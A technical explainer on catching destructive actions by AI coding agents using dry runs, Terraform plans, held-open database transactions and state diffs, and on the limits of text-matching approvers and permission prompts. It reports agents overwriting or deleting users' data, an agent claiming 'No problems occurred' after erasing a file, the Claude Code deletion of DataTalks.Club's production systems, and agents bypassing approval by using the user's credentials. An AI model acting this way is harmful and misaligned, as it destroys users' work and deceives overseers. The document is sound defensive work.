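# Detecting destructive AI agent actions by their effects: dry runs, transactions and state diffs

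## Why the text of a command does not show what it will destroy

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools in a loop and reading their results. The most widely used agents write software. A developer asks for a bug fix, and the model reads files, edits them, runs the tests and tries again, sometimes for hundreds of rounds. The model produces only text, and a separate program called the harness executes each tool call and returns the result. Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI are products built on such harnesses, and they commonly run on the developer's machine with the developer's privileges.

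A call to a file-editing tool contains the file's path, the old text and the new text, so it shows what will change. A shell tool accepts any command, which is a line of text that specifies which programs the operating system should run and with what arguments. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a small experimental harness and lists the side effects of its shell tool as "anything the command does". The harness records which files the editing tools change, but not which files shell commands change. That is a large gap, because shell commands made up more than 45% of all tool calls in the real coding sessions described in *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026).

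A destructive action deletes, overwrites or corrupts state the user wanted kept. Removing a directory is therefore not destructive if the user wanted it removed. To stop destructive actions, harnesses add an approval step before execution, in which a rule, a second model or a person decides whether the model's proposed action may take effect.

Most approvers work by text matching, which means they decide from the wording of the command or the request. Fan and colleagues' harness rejects six kinds of command by default, including `rm -rf`, which deletes a directory and everything under it. It runs thirteen read-only commands automatically and sends everything else for approval. Commercial rule sets are longer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) counts about 150 default rules in Claude Code and 122 in VS Code Copilot, where they take up 5,600 lines of code.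 A model that judges whether a command sounds dangerous is also matching text, though it interprets the wording better than fixed rules do.

Where no rule applies, a person gets a prompt asking whether to proceed. The one pictured in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code contains the description "Run the test suite" and the command `npm test`. But `npm test` runs whatever line the project's configuration file lists under "test", and that line is not in the prompt.

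The alternative is effect-based detection, in which the approver judges an action by the changes it makes, or by a preview of them, before they become permanent.

### One command in two workspaces

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to remove the build artifacts (compiled files that a program can regenerate from source code) and then recompile. The agent proposes `make clean && make`, an ordinary command that a human programmer would also type.

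`make` is a common build tool with almost no fixed behaviour. It looks in the current directory for a file called `Makefile`, finds the entry (the "target") whose name matches its argument, and runs the shell commands under it. `clean` is the name programmers conventionally give to a target that deletes build output, not an operation built into `make`. The `&&` runs the second command only if the first succeeds.

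Suppose the `clean` target deletes the directory `build/`. The second `make` then regenerates it, and the developer has lost nothing. But suppose the `clean` target in another workspace deletes `src/`, which holds the source code, and `.git/`, where the Git version-control system keeps earlier versions. The developer could have quickly restored the last committed version of the source if `.git/` were intact, but with both directories gone, recovery depends on a copy somewhere else.

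The command's text is identical in both cases, so an approver that sees only the text has to give the same answer in both. Allowing the command destroys one project, and blocking it stops a harmless action in the other, which is a false block. A stricter rule or a more capable model does not help, because the missing information is not in the text. When Wu and colleagues tested approvers on matched pairs like this, those without evidence of effects tended to block both commands or neither.

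In this example, the approver could find out what the command will destroy by reading the Makefile, and a careful agent might read it unprompted. But a Makefile can call a script, which can call another script, which can run a compiled program whose source nobody has. Anyone who follows these calls is predicting the command's effect, and the prediction gets less reliable with each call.

Even the complete source code does not show the state of the disk. In September 2026 a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. The agent had been rebuilding a test environment. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* explains that the environment contained junctions, which are pointers to folders elsewhere, and that the clean-up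 treated them as ordinary folders and followed them into the working files. It also damaged the Git database beyond recovery. This is one person's account, from a Reddit post that its author later deleted. But the mechanism is familiar, and a deletion command need not include a junction's destination, which is recorded on the disk.

### Many commands, one effect; one command, many effects

Zhong and colleagues write that different commands can have the same effect and that the same command can have different effects. The Makefile example illustrates one of these two problems.

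Any program can delete files through the operating system, and compilers, package managers and version-control tools do so in ordinary work. To prevent deletion, a list of forbidden commands would have to name every program that might delete something, and nobody can complete such a list. An attacker can also get around a filter that checks a command's wording, and so can an agent that is only trying to finish its task.

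A rule about the standard deletion command would probably cover little of what agents run. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) counts 153,496 action commands, of which 3.0% use the deletion command `rm`. Another 21.2% run Python scripts, where the command typically gives the script's name but the effects depend on its contents. The largest group, at 29.2%, writes a whole file at once. Such a command can have identical wording whether it creates a new file or replaces one that somebody needed.

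Even a destructive command as simple as `rm` has different effects depending on its options and the state of the filesystem. Plain `rm` followed by a path deletes a file, but fails if the path leads to a directory or to nothing. One option makes it delete directories with all their contents, and another suppresses errors about missing files. *Caruca* (Lamprou, Lazarek and colleagues, 2025) aims to describe precisely what shell commands do. It combined options, kinds of argument and filesystem states to generate 8,749,056 configurations for `rm` alone, even with a limit of four flags and options per command.

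Small details of wording can also change what a command deletes. In one case that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent tried to delete a file named `~`. The shell interprets an unquoted tilde as the user's home directory, so the command deleted that directory instead.

Caruca uses a language model to read a command's manual, but only to work out which options exist and what type of argument each one takes. To learn what the command does, Caruca runs it in a sandbox, a closed-off environment, and records its requests to the operating system and its changes to files. The resulting descriptions were correct for 59 of 60 commands. A text matcher that looked up each command in a library of such descriptions might work well for `rm` or `cp`. But for `make` or `python3`, the most accurate general description is that the program runs whatever the file contains, which doesn't tell the approver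 what the command will destroy.

Vendors acknowledge the limits of checking a command's text. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*, part of the documentation for the VS Code editor, describes automatic approval of terminal commands as "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary". Anthropic's documentation likewise states that a rule denying a command covers the form the model usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program".

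Text matching is still useful, but it is not enough on its own. It takes almost no compute, catches the obvious cases, and checks a command before it runs, which matters when the effect cannot be undone.

### What 290 public reports contain

The best collection of cases so far is by Zhong and colleagues, who gathered 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files. They left out duplicates and any case where the user had explicitly requested the destructive action. Most of the reports (205) are issues on GitHub, where users report software bugs. Another 31 come from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blog posts and 11 from the National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of security flaws. The reports cover 13 harnesses. Claude Code (97) and Codex (61) have the most, but this may reflect little more than how many people use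 each product and where they complain.

They analysed 100 reports by hand to define the labels. An agent then labelled all 290, including those 100, so they could compare its labels with their own. They reviewed its output and refined the definitions as they went. They classed 158 reports as incidents, with confirmed harm, 49 as exploits, where somebody demonstrated an attack path, and 83 as weaknesses, which are flaws with no demonstrated impact. The harm figures cover only the 207 incidents and exploits, and each percentage excludes reports where the answer is unknown.

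Overwriting is the most common kind of harm, at 44%, and typically replaces source files with placeholder text or cuts them to zero bytes. Deletion accounts for 39%, and leaks of secrets, such as passwords and access keys, for 17%. Rules built around deletion commands therefore target the less common of the two ways to lose data. In 42% of cases the harm reached outside the project directory, into system files, personal files or credentials, where the project's version control does not help.

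Among reports with known recoverability, 40% describe irreversible harm, with total loss of the data in 23% and partial loss, such as work not yet committed to Git, in 17%. The harm took substantial effort to repair in another 29% and was easy to repair in the remaining 31%.

An agent's own account of what happened is poor evidence. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction is known, it carried on as though nothing had gone wrong. One agent wrote "No problems occurred" immediately after erasing a file.

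Zhong and colleagues then traced causes across all 290 reports, allowing several causes per report. Failures of the harness contributed to 218. In 52 of these, about 18% of all reports, one cause was a filter that checked the command string but missed what the command would do. In 31 reports, the approval prompt gave the person too little information to judge by, and in 80 the user had switched to approving everything automatically. That switch is not surprising, given a figure from Anthropic, cited by Wu and colleagues, that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts.

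The direct evidence against text matching is the 52 reports and the 31 uninformative prompts, two groups that may overlap. Many of the other failures began with a model pursuing the wrong goal or ignoring an instruction. Checking effects might have caught those too, but the counts are not evidence that it would have.

Public reports are also not a random sample, because people post about losing a home directory but rarely about sessions where everything worked. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead used logs of 20,574 coding sessions from ordinary use, and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. Of these, 1,372 involved damage to a system, and only 11 involved damage that was hard to reverse. Those 11 are 0.07% of all episodes, far below the 40% cited earlier.

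The figure of 11 is uncertain because the method misses any harm that the developer did not mention in the conversation, the logs come from people who chose to make them public, and the model that graded severity agreed with human experts only 64% of the time. Developers also corrected the agents as they worked, and Tang and colleagues doubt this will continue as people delegate longer tasks. The two studies suggest that irreversible damage is rare per session but severe when it happens, though neither gives a rate for destructive commands.

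### Tools that appear on no list

Text matching works best on well-known commands. `rm`, `git` and `cp` have public manuals, and the people who write default rules know them well. If a model acts as approver, its training text presumably included many examples of them. Legacy software and tools that a company wrote for itself have none of these advantages.

Suppose an accounting department has run a program called `eodproc` every night for twenty years, and an agent proposes the command `eodproc -r 7`. The command might reprint the report for day 7, or it might reset ledger 7. The program's name is not on any list of dangerous or safe commands, and the argument has no publicly known meaning. *An Order-Aware Dataflow Model for Parallel Unix Pipelines* (2020) notes that Unix commands are unlimited in number, may behave in arbitrary ways, and may exist only as binaries, without readable source.

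Handwritten descriptions of commands have gaps even for well-known software. Lamprou and colleagues checked four existing systems that rely on such descriptions against a four-command script from a public web library. Each system lacked a description for at least one of the commands. Caruca would need documentation to do better, and an old internal tool may have none.

When a command is unfamiliar, such as `eodproc`, the harness typically asks the user, who may know no more about it than the model does. The prompt may also include an option to stop asking. In Claude Code, choosing this option for `npm test` saves a rule that covers `npm test` with any arguments, in every later session in that repository. VS Code has a similar option. If an in-house program's arguments determine whether it produces a harmless report or erases a ledger, a tired user could approve both with one click.

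### Preview or stage, observe, judge, commit or roll back

The remedy is to get evidence of a command's effect before it becomes final. Every method follows the same sequence, and the methods differ mainly in how they carry out the first step.

That step is to preview or stage the action. In a dry run, a tool reports what it would do without doing it. Staging lets the action proceed but writes its changes to a separate layer, so the real data stays untouched. An open database transaction works similarly, as does YoloFS, the filesystem that Zhong and colleagues built. Shadow execution runs the real command in an isolated copy of the system. A snapshot saves the system's state, which can later be compared with the new state or restored.

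The next step is to observe the action's effects, usually as a state diff, which lists the differences between the system's state before and after the action. For `make clean` in the harmless workspace, the diff lists files under `build/`. In the other workspace, it lists everything under `src/` and `.git/`. The approver can now tell the two runs apart and decide differently on each.

A diff shows that 400 files are gone but not whether the user wanted them gone, so the approver still has to compare the changes with the task. The diff is also limited by the coverage of the mechanism that produces it, meaning the share of the agent's possible effects that the mechanism can observe before they become permanent.

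If the approver accepts the changes, the harness commits them permanently. Otherwise it rolls them back, which discards them. Rollback cannot undo external effects, those outside the copied or staged state, such as a sent email or a call to a remote service. The `make clean` case has no such effects, so rollback leaves the source code and history in place. The harness can then tell the model why the approver refused the changes, and the model can propose deleting only `build/`.

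## Dry-run flags: what a preview reports and what it leaves out

Many command-line tools have a dry-run option, such as `--dry-run` or `-n`. This is usually the easiest way for an approver to get evidence of a command's effects, because it needs no copy of the data. A good preview also runs the tool's own logic against the actual disk or server.

For instance, `rsync --delete` copies one directory to another and deletes any files in the destination that the source lacks. If the source is an external disk that isn't plugged in, its directory may be empty, and the dry run then lists every file in the backup for deletion, even though the command is the same as on any other night.

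### Five kinds of dry run

The name covers very different computations, from a full list of deletions to a check of the user's permissions.

| What the tool computes | Example | What goes in | What comes out | What stays invisible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The commands it would run | `make -n` | A Makefile and a target | The text of shell commands | What those commands would do |
| The items it would act on | `git clean -n`, `rsync --dry-run` | Options and the files now on disk | Paths to delete or copy | The value of the lost contents, and whether another copy exists |
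| The gap between desired and recorded state | `terraform plan` | A configuration, a state file and the current settings of the resources in it | Resources to create, update, replace or delete | Anything missing from the state file, and what the cloud service deletes along with a resource |
| The server's answer to a request | `kubectl --dry-run=server`, `kubectl diff` | A description of an object, and the live object | The object the server would save, or a diff | What other programs do once the server has saved it |
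| Permission to make a request | `DryRun` in Amazon's EC2 | A request and the caller's credentials | One of two error codes | Every effect of the request |

`make -n` would help with the two workspaces described earlier. `make -n clean` might print `rm -rf build` in one and `rm -rf src .git` in the other, and an approver could tell them apart. But the approver is still matching text, now that of the commands `make` would run. If the Makefile calls `./scripts/clean.sh`, the preview shows only that line and not the commands inside the script.

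Previews of chained commands can also mislead, because the earlier commands haven't actually run. Suppose an approver previews `make clean && make` by adding `-n` to both halves. The first preview deletes nothing, so the compiled files are still there for the second, which may report that there is nothing to do. In the real run, the second `make` recompiles the whole project. A reply in the mailing-list thread *install --dry-run broken?* (2010) explains the same fault in Python's old packaging tool, where the build step was also a dry run, so the later steps had no files to copy.

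A list of paths is better evidence. `git clean -n` lists the untracked files that `git clean` would delete. Git has never recorded these files, so it cannot restore them. The list is accurate only for the options used to produce it. For example, `git clean -n` leaves out ignored files, which often include local passwords and settings, but `git clean -fdx` deletes them.

Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, has several previews in its command-line client, `kubectl`. The `--dry-run=client` flag prints the object the client would send, without having the server check it. With `--dry-run=server`, the server validates the request and fills in defaults as usual but doesn't save the result. `kubectl diff` compares that result with the live object.

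None of these previews covers what Kubernetes controllers do next. Controllers are programs that watch the saved objects and act on any change. A diff in which `replicas` goes from 3 to 0 looks tiny, but a controller will then shut down every running copy of the program. Similarly, a dry run of deleting a namespace (a named group of objects) prints the namespace's name but not the databases inside it.

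The `DryRun` parameter in EC2, Amazon's service for renting virtual servers, has the most misleading name, because it checks the caller's permission and doesn't preview the effects. A request to terminate a server with `DryRun` set returns `DryRunOperation` if the caller has permission and `UnauthorizedOperation` if not. An approver that treated `DryRunOperation` as a sign of safety would be wrong, because it means the caller can terminate the server.

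### Previews that run code or skip steps

Some dry runs make real changes. According to the GNU manual, `make -n` still executes any recipe line that begins with `+` or contains `$(MAKE)`, and any recipe it needs to update an included makefile. The `$(MAKE)` exception lets a preview continue into subdirectories, where `make` calls itself, but it applies to the whole line. Previewing a target with the recipe line `rm -rf build && $(MAKE) all` therefore deletes `build`.

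The problem is worse with pip, Python's package installer, because strangers wrote the code that runs. Python packages come either as wheels, which are ready to copy into place, or as source distributions, which need a build step that can run any code the package's author included. With `--dry-run`, pip can produce a detailed list of what it would have installed, in a format that pip's *Installation Report* describes. To compile that list, pip may have to build a source distribution, so the preview itself can run the author's code.

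The security researcher Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who writes as moyix, tried to dry-run every package in the public index. *Someone's Been Messing With My Subnormals!* (moyix, 2022) warns against doing this, because pip will execute code from the packages' setup files and leave "a giant mess to clean up". In *Python packaging*, zahlman quotes a fuller account of the attempt, which was meant to cover 397,267 packages. One package put pictures in the home directory, and another tried to run `sudo`, which requests administrator rights. zahlman points out that many of the packages would have been wheels, so the number that ran code was smaller.

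zahlman also reproduced the fault without an internet connection. The test used a tiny source distribution whose build script did nothing except stop with a message. Asking pip merely to download the package was enough to make the message appear, and zahlman reports that `--dry-run` has the same problem. The reason is mundane: pip builds the package to check that its name and version match the request, even though both are already in the filename.

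Later versions of pip partly fixed the problem. PyPA's *Announcement* (2025), from the group that maintains pip, states that from version 25.3 a dry run no longer downloads whole packages if the index supplies their metadata separately. pelson (2025), who wrote the change, tested it on a local index that supplied metadata for a source distribution. The new code fetched a 74-byte metadata file and stopped, whereas the old code downloaded the package and began to prepare a build. But pelson knew of no real index that supplied such metadata for source distributions, so the warning still applied to them. The option `--only-binary=:all:` avoids the problem by restricting pip to wheels.

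Other previews leave out changes. Ansible configures remote machines by working through a file of tasks, each of which calls a module, a small program for one kind of job. Its preview is called check mode. According to Ansible's *Validating tasks*, modules that support check mode report the changes they would have made, while the rest do nothing and report nothing. An approver that counts reported changes therefore gets zero both for a task that would change nothing and for one that Ansible could not preview. According to TechTarget's *Try out an Ansible dry run in under 5 minutes*, the `shell` and `command` modules don't support check mode. An approver most needs to see previews of these two because they run arbitrary commands.

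Check mode also produces no output for tasks whose conditions depend on the result of an earlier task. Anyone who writes a task can mark it `check_mode: false`, and it will then make real changes during the preview. Even a module that supports check mode may report inexact values. The hosting company IONOS warns in *Check Mode and Diff*, the documentation for its own module, that the values returned in check mode differ from those the server returns.

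PowerShell, Microsoft's command shell, relies on each command's author to implement previews correctly. The author declares support for the preview option, `-WhatIf`, and then has to put a check before every change. Once support is declared, PowerShell accepts the option even if the checks are missing. If the author forgot the check and the command deletes files by calling an outside program, running it with `-WhatIf` deletes the files.

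### Turning a Terraform plan into a rule

HashiCorp's Terraform, which manages cloud resources such as servers, databases and networks, has one of the most thorough previews in common use. A configuration lists the resources the user wants, and a state file records the real ones that Terraform already manages. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, Terraform reads the current settings of the resources in the state file, compares them with the configuration, and proposes actions that would make the two match. An option to skip the reading step makes planning faster, but the plan may then be wrong.

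A program can read the plan and decide what to do with it. The following commands save a plan, convert it to JSON (a text format for structured data), and use `jq`, a tool for searching JSON, to count the resources the plan would delete and list their types.

```
terraform plan -out tfplan
terraform show -json tfplan > tfplan.json

jq '[.resource_changes[]
     | select(.change.actions | index("delete"))] | length' tfplan.json

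jq -r '.resource_changes[]
     | select(.change.actions | index("delete")) | .type' tfplan.json \
     | sort | uniq -c
```

HashiCorp's tutorial *Create a Terraform plan* sets up one virtual server and three randomly generated names. Its last step uses the `-destroy` option to create a plan to destroy everything. For that plan, the first search would print 4, and the second would print one `aws_instance` and three `random_pet`.

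The harness might then apply any plan that deletes nothing. If a plan deletes a resource that holds data, such as a database (`aws_db_instance`) or a storage bucket (`aws_s3_bucket`), the harness would refuse and ask a person. For other deletions, it would compare the count with a limit that suits the task. It should also refuse if Terraform failed to finish the plan, which the JSON marks as `errored`.

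The search for "delete" also has to catch replacements, in which Terraform deletes a resource and creates a new one in its place. In the tutorial, changing one input variable forces Terraform to replace one of the random names, which is harmless, but replacing a database could leave an empty one. HashiCorp's *JSON Output Format Overview* explains that a replacement is listed as two actions, "delete" and "create", in either order, so that a program can find every deletion by scanning for "delete".

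The same rule fails on Terraform's other machine-readable format, a stream of messages printed during planning, because "replace" is a separate action there, according to HashiCorp's *Machine-Readable UI*. A sample in the forum thread *Terraform plan* ends with a message that counts additions, changes and removals but doesn't include resource types. A reply in the thread recommends the saved plan instead.

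Some destructive changes do not appear as a "delete" in the plan. Setting a database's backup retention to zero days is listed as an "update", but it makes Amazon delete the existing automated backups. To catch this, the rule has to compare the values before and after the change. The plan also does not predict the effects of provisioners, which are scripts that run when Terraform creates or destroys a resource. Some code can run even during planning, because the `external` data source runs a program chosen by the configuration's author while Terraform is still working out the plan.

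After the rule has accepted the plan, the harness should apply the saved file:

```
terraform apply tfplan
```

According to HashiCorp's *terraform apply command*, running `terraform apply` without the saved plan's filename creates a new plan, which may differ from the one the approver checked if anything has changed in between. With the filename, Terraform performs the operations in the saved plan without a confirmation prompt, so the rule has to run before the command. Terraform also rejects a saved plan if the state file has changed since the plan was created. The harness should keep the plan where the agent cannot overwrite it.

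Few previews work like this. According to pip's documentation, its report cannot be fed back into an installation, so the real run works out the packages again. Shadow execution involves a similar choice between keeping the rehearsed result and running the command again.

Plan files contain passwords and keys in plain text, including values the user marked as sensitive. If the approver is a language model, the harness should first reduce the plan to names, types, actions and the few settings the rule needs.

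### The DataTalks.Club deletion

On 26 February 2026, Claude Code destroyed the production systems of DataTalks.Club, which runs free online courses in data engineering and machine learning. The founder, Alexey Grigorev, teaches Terraform. Grigorev gives a timeline and takes the blame in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, and a later Rootly interview, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, adds some details. Nearly everything known about the case comes from Grigorev, but the account is specific and unflattering to its author.

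Grigorev decided to add a new website to the Terraform setup that already ran the course platform. Claude Code advised keeping the two separate, but Grigorev overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. The state file was still on an old computer, so Terraform started with an empty state on the new laptop, and its plan listed about a hundred resources to create instead of the five or six Grigorev had expected.

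The preview contained a clear warning. But Claude Code was running in a mode that skips permission prompts, and it started to apply the plan while Grigorev was still taking in the number. By the time he stopped it, Terraform had created some duplicates of existing resources.

A rule that checked only for deletions would have accepted this plan, because Terraform can only delete what is in its state file, and the state file was empty. A limit on the number of new resources would have caught the mistake.

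Claude Code then began deleting the duplicates one by one with Amazon's own command-line tool. No Terraform plan covers deletions made that way, so a rule on plans protects the account only to the extent that the harness controls other routes to it. Meanwhile, Grigorev copied the old Terraform folder to the new laptop and pointed the agent to it. Claude Code unpacked the archive into the working folder, replacing the state file with the one that described production, and Grigorev did not notice. Claude Code then suggested `terraform destroy` as a cleaner way to finish, and Grigorev, still thinking of the duplicates, let it go ahead.

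The command deleted the private network, the server cluster, the load balancers and the database, which held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates, but the deletion also depended on the swapped state file. If `terraform destroy` had run a few minutes earlier, it would have used a different state file and left production intact.

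Neither account mentions anyone reading the destroy plan. Terraform always makes one, and `terraform destroy` normally waits for the user to approve it, but Grigorev's timeline describes an "auto-approve command". Since Terraform builds the plan from the same state file it is about to act on, the plan would have listed the production database, and the rule in the example above would have rejected it.

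A tired person might still have approved it. If the duplicates had included a database, Grigorev would have expected to see one on the list, and only its identifier would have shown that it was the wrong one. A saved plan would have been safer here too. If Claude Code had saved a plan to destroy the duplicates before unpacking the archive, Terraform would have rejected that plan afterwards because the state file no longer matched.

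The plan would have shown much less about the backups. Grigorev had not known that Amazon would delete the nightly snapshots along with the database. Terraform does not track automated snapshots as separate resources, so the plan would not have listed them. The only hint would have been a setting called `delete_automated_backups`, on by default, among the dozens of attributes listed for the database.

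Amazon's support staff found a copy of the database that customers couldn't see and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. One table in it had 1,943,200 rows. Grigorev now reads every Terraform plan and runs the commands by hand. He has also turned on deletion protection and keeps backups that neither Terraform nor deleting the database can affect.

### Testing a flag before relying on it

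An agent cannot safely guess which option gives a dry run. Even within Git, `git push -n` is a dry run, while `git commit -n` makes a real commit and skips some of the project's checks. An in-house program like the earlier `eodproc` might ignore options it does not recognise, and then `eodproc --dry-run -r 7` would be a real run.

A tester can check a dry-run flag on disposable state before relying on it elsewhere. For `git clean`, this could be a repository in a virtual machine, containing untracked files, ignored files, an untracked directory and a link to a folder elsewhere. The tester records the path and checksum of every file, runs `git clean -nd`, and records them again. The two records should be identical. Then the tester runs `git clean -fd` and compares the files before and after. The paths that disappeared should be exactly the ones the preview listed.

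The first comparison catches previews that make changes, as long as it covers the whole machine. The pictures from Dolan-Gavitt's dry run ended up in the home directory, where a diff of the project folder would have missed them. A diff of files also misses network requests, so the tester needs to log or block those separately.

The second comparison catches incomplete forecasts. A deletion that the preview didn't predict should disqualify the flag, while a predicted deletion that never happens only causes a false block. This comparison doesn't work for some flags. `make -n` prints commands, which a program cannot match against a list of lost files, and EC2's `DryRun` doesn't predict effects.

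A pass applies only to the version and options tested, as pip's change of behaviour in 25.3 shows. For Ansible it covers one module, for PowerShell one command, and for `make` one Makefile. Anyone who has built a disposable copy to test a Makefile's dry run can find out more directly what the real command does by running it there. Some mainframe, business and network systems also have test modes, and the same test works on them if their owners can spare a disposable system.

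## Database transactions held open for review

A dry run is only as reliable as its preview code. Most databases allow a more general check because they can run the real statement, show the result and then undo it.

A transaction is a group of statements that a database makes permanent together or not at all. In SQL, `BEGIN` opens a transaction, `COMMIT` makes its changes permanent and `ROLLBACK` discards them. Until the commit, queries in the session that opened the transaction return the changed data, while queries in other sessions normally return the old data. Without an open transaction, most databases commit each statement as soon as it finishes, so an agent's mistaken `DELETE` may be permanent within a second.

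PostgreSQL and MySQL keep the old data in different ways, which affects how long a rollback takes. PostgreSQL leaves a deleted row in place and marks it with the deleting transaction's ID. To roll back, it only has to record that the transaction was aborted, which is quick even for a million rows. MySQL's default storage engine, InnoDB, stores the information needed to restore the old rows in an undo log. It has to work back through that log to roll back, so undoing a huge deletion can take longer than the deletion did.

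The harness opens a transaction, runs the agent's statement, measures the effect and waits for the approver's decision. The harness has to own the connection, because an agent that controls it can send `COMMIT` itself. In *Guarded Commits*, Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026) likewise require that, in any approval system, only a separate program that checks the approval may hold the credential for the final action. They note that otherwise an agent in Claude Code or Cursor could typically use the user's own credentials to bypass the check.

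### A deletion of 40 rows that removes 50,000

Suppose a shop has 50,000 customers in its database, and 40 of them are fake accounts left over from a load test. A table called `test_accounts` lists those 40. The user asks an agent to delete them, and the harness runs the agent's `DELETE` on a fresh PostgreSQL connection, with its own statements around it:

```sql
BEGIN;
SET LOCAL lock_timeout = '2s';
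SET LOCAL idle_in_transaction_session_timeout = '30s';

DELETE FROM customers
WHERE id IN (SELECT id FROM test_accounts)
RETURNING id, email, created_at;

SET CONSTRAINTS ALL IMMEDIATE;

SELECT relname, n_tup_ins, n_tup_upd, n_tup_del
FROM pg_stat_xact_user_tables
WHERE n_tup_ins + n_tup_upd + n_tup_del > 0;
```

The `DELETE` looks fine but matches all 50,000 customers. The column in `test_accounts` is called `customer_id`, and the table has no column called `id`, so `id` refers to the ID of the customer row being checked. The condition therefore compares each customer's ID with itself, and PostgreSQL raises no error. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) describes a check in the database tool Prisma that rejects any `DELETE` without a `WHERE` clause, but this one has a `WHERE` clause and would pass.

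PostgreSQL answers `DELETE 50000`, which is already enough to refuse. But that figure covers only the table named in the statement. Other tables can refer to a customer through a foreign key, and the database's designer chooses what happens to those rows when the customer goes. With `ON DELETE CASCADE`, PostgreSQL deletes them too. The last query counts the changes in every table the transaction has touched:

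```
     relname     | n_tup_ins | n_tup_upd | n_tup_del
-----------------+-----------+-----------+-----------
 customers       |         0 |         0 |     50000
 orders          |         0 |         0 |    182400
 order_items     |         0 |         0 |    611300
 support_tickets |         0 |      9150 |         0
```

The statement has deleted 843,700 rows, about seventeen per customer. It has also changed 9,150 support tickets, because their foreign key sets the customer ID to null instead of deleting the ticket.

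The `RETURNING` line makes PostgreSQL send back the deleted rows, and the harness keeps a few as a sample. If the sample contains ordinary customers' names and email addresses, even an approver who had no expected count would notice the problem. `SET CONSTRAINTS ALL IMMEDIATE` runs any postponed checks and triggers (code that runs automatically when data changes) before the review. Without that line, the database could leave some of them until the commit, and a trigger could change more rows after the approver had said yes.

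The approver expected 40 customers, so the harness sends `ROLLBACK` and passes the counts to the model. The model corrects the column name and tries again. This time the counts might be 40 customers, 112 orders and 260 order items, and the harness can commit if the user wanted the test orders deleted as well.

Other statements need different measurements. An `UPDATE` that sets every price to zero leaves the number of rows unchanged, so the sample has to pair old values with new ones. PostgreSQL 18 can return both from the same statement with, for example, `RETURNING old.price, new.price`. `TRUNCATE`, which empties a whole table, does not add to the count of deleted rows, and a dropped table disappears from the view. To detect either, the harness needs a list of tables and their row counts from before the statement ran. MySQL has no direct equivalent of the view and no `RETURNING`, so the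 harness has to query the related tables before and after the statement. On old databases, triggers can also log each change.

Termaxa, a tool that checks agents' shell commands, previews database damage without running the statement. For `DROP TABLE users`, its documentation shows an estimate of 50,000 rows and lists three tables that refer to `users`. The estimate comes from PostgreSQL's query-planning statistics, so it can be out of date, but it takes almost no computing resources and locks no data. However, a table's size would not have revealed the mistake in the example, which can only be found by checking which rows the condition matches.

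### What two hours of holding costs

A rule takes milliseconds to compare four numbers with a limit, and a language model might take two seconds. A human reviewer who is away can take two hours, and the transaction holds its locks throughout the review.

PostgreSQL locks every row the transaction has deleted or changed. Postgres Pro, a company that develops a version of PostgreSQL, explains that the database stores these locks in the rows themselves, so a transaction can hold any number of them. Other sessions can still read the old rows, but a session that tries to change one has to wait until the transaction ends. If the transaction has deleted a customer's row, new orders for that customer also have to wait, because PostgreSQL must lock the row against deletion before adding an order that refers to it.

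Suppose the shop takes five orders a second. A two-second check would delay about ten orders, which few customers would notice. Over two hours, the locks would block 36,000 orders. PostgreSQL accepts 100 connections by default. If each waiting order occupies one, none are left after 20 seconds, and even pages that only read data stop loading. *How to deal with long running transactions OLTP* recommends that web applications cut off any single query after 15 or 30 seconds. With a 15-second limit, at most 75 orders wait at once. The shop's pages keep loading, but every order from an existing customer fails until the review ends.

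The correct version of the statement would lock only 40 fake customers and their orders, which nobody would be waiting for. More damaging deletions lock more data that others need, so the deletions that most deserve careful human review also block the most work while they are held open.

However, even the 40-row version can stop the shop from querying `customers`. According to PostgreSQL's manual, a `DELETE` also takes a table lock called ROW EXCLUSIVE, which lets others read and write but conflicts with the stronger lock needed for most changes to a table's structure. If a colleague tries to add a column to `customers` during the review, that command has to wait. Bytebase's *Postgres Timeout Explained* adds that a waiting transaction blocks later ones that need a conflicting lock. Adding a column conflicts even with reading, so every new query on `customers` waits behind the colleague's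 command, which is waiting for the reviewer's transaction to end. MySQL has a similar queue.

Holding a transaction open also delays cleanup. PostgreSQL's `VACUUM` process removes old row versions once no transaction can still need them. In an example from CYBERTEC, a PostgreSQL consultancy, one session opens a transaction and sits idle while another makes a series of huge changes. `VACUUM` can run, but it cannot remove the dead rows while the idle session exists. If an application updates 500 rows a second, a two-second hold delays the cleanup of about 1,000 old versions, and a two-hour hold delays 3.6 million. InnoDB has the same problem with its undo log. InnoDB can also lock the gaps between rows, and it may lock every row it scans if the deletion's condition has no suitable index, so a held deletion can block inserts too.

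PostgreSQL has a timeout for idle transactions, but it is off by default (set to zero), according to postgresqlco.nf's *idle_in_transaction_session_timeout*. CYBERTEC's *idle_in_transaction_session_timeout* suggests 30 to 60 seconds. When the time runs out, PostgreSQL ends the session and rolls the transaction back. A two-second check would finish within that limit, but if a reviewer approves after 90 minutes, the transaction will already have been rolled back. The harness should treat a timeout as a refusal.

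*All your GUCs in a row*, a series on PostgreSQL settings, explains that the timer restarts each time the session finishes a command and becomes idle again. A harness could keep the transaction open for review by sending a trivial query every few seconds, but this would bring back all the problems described above. PostgreSQL 17 added `transaction_timeout`, which limits the length of the whole transaction, so these queries can't extend it past the limit. MySQL has no timeout specifically for idle transactions, and by default it disconnects an idle session only after eight hours.

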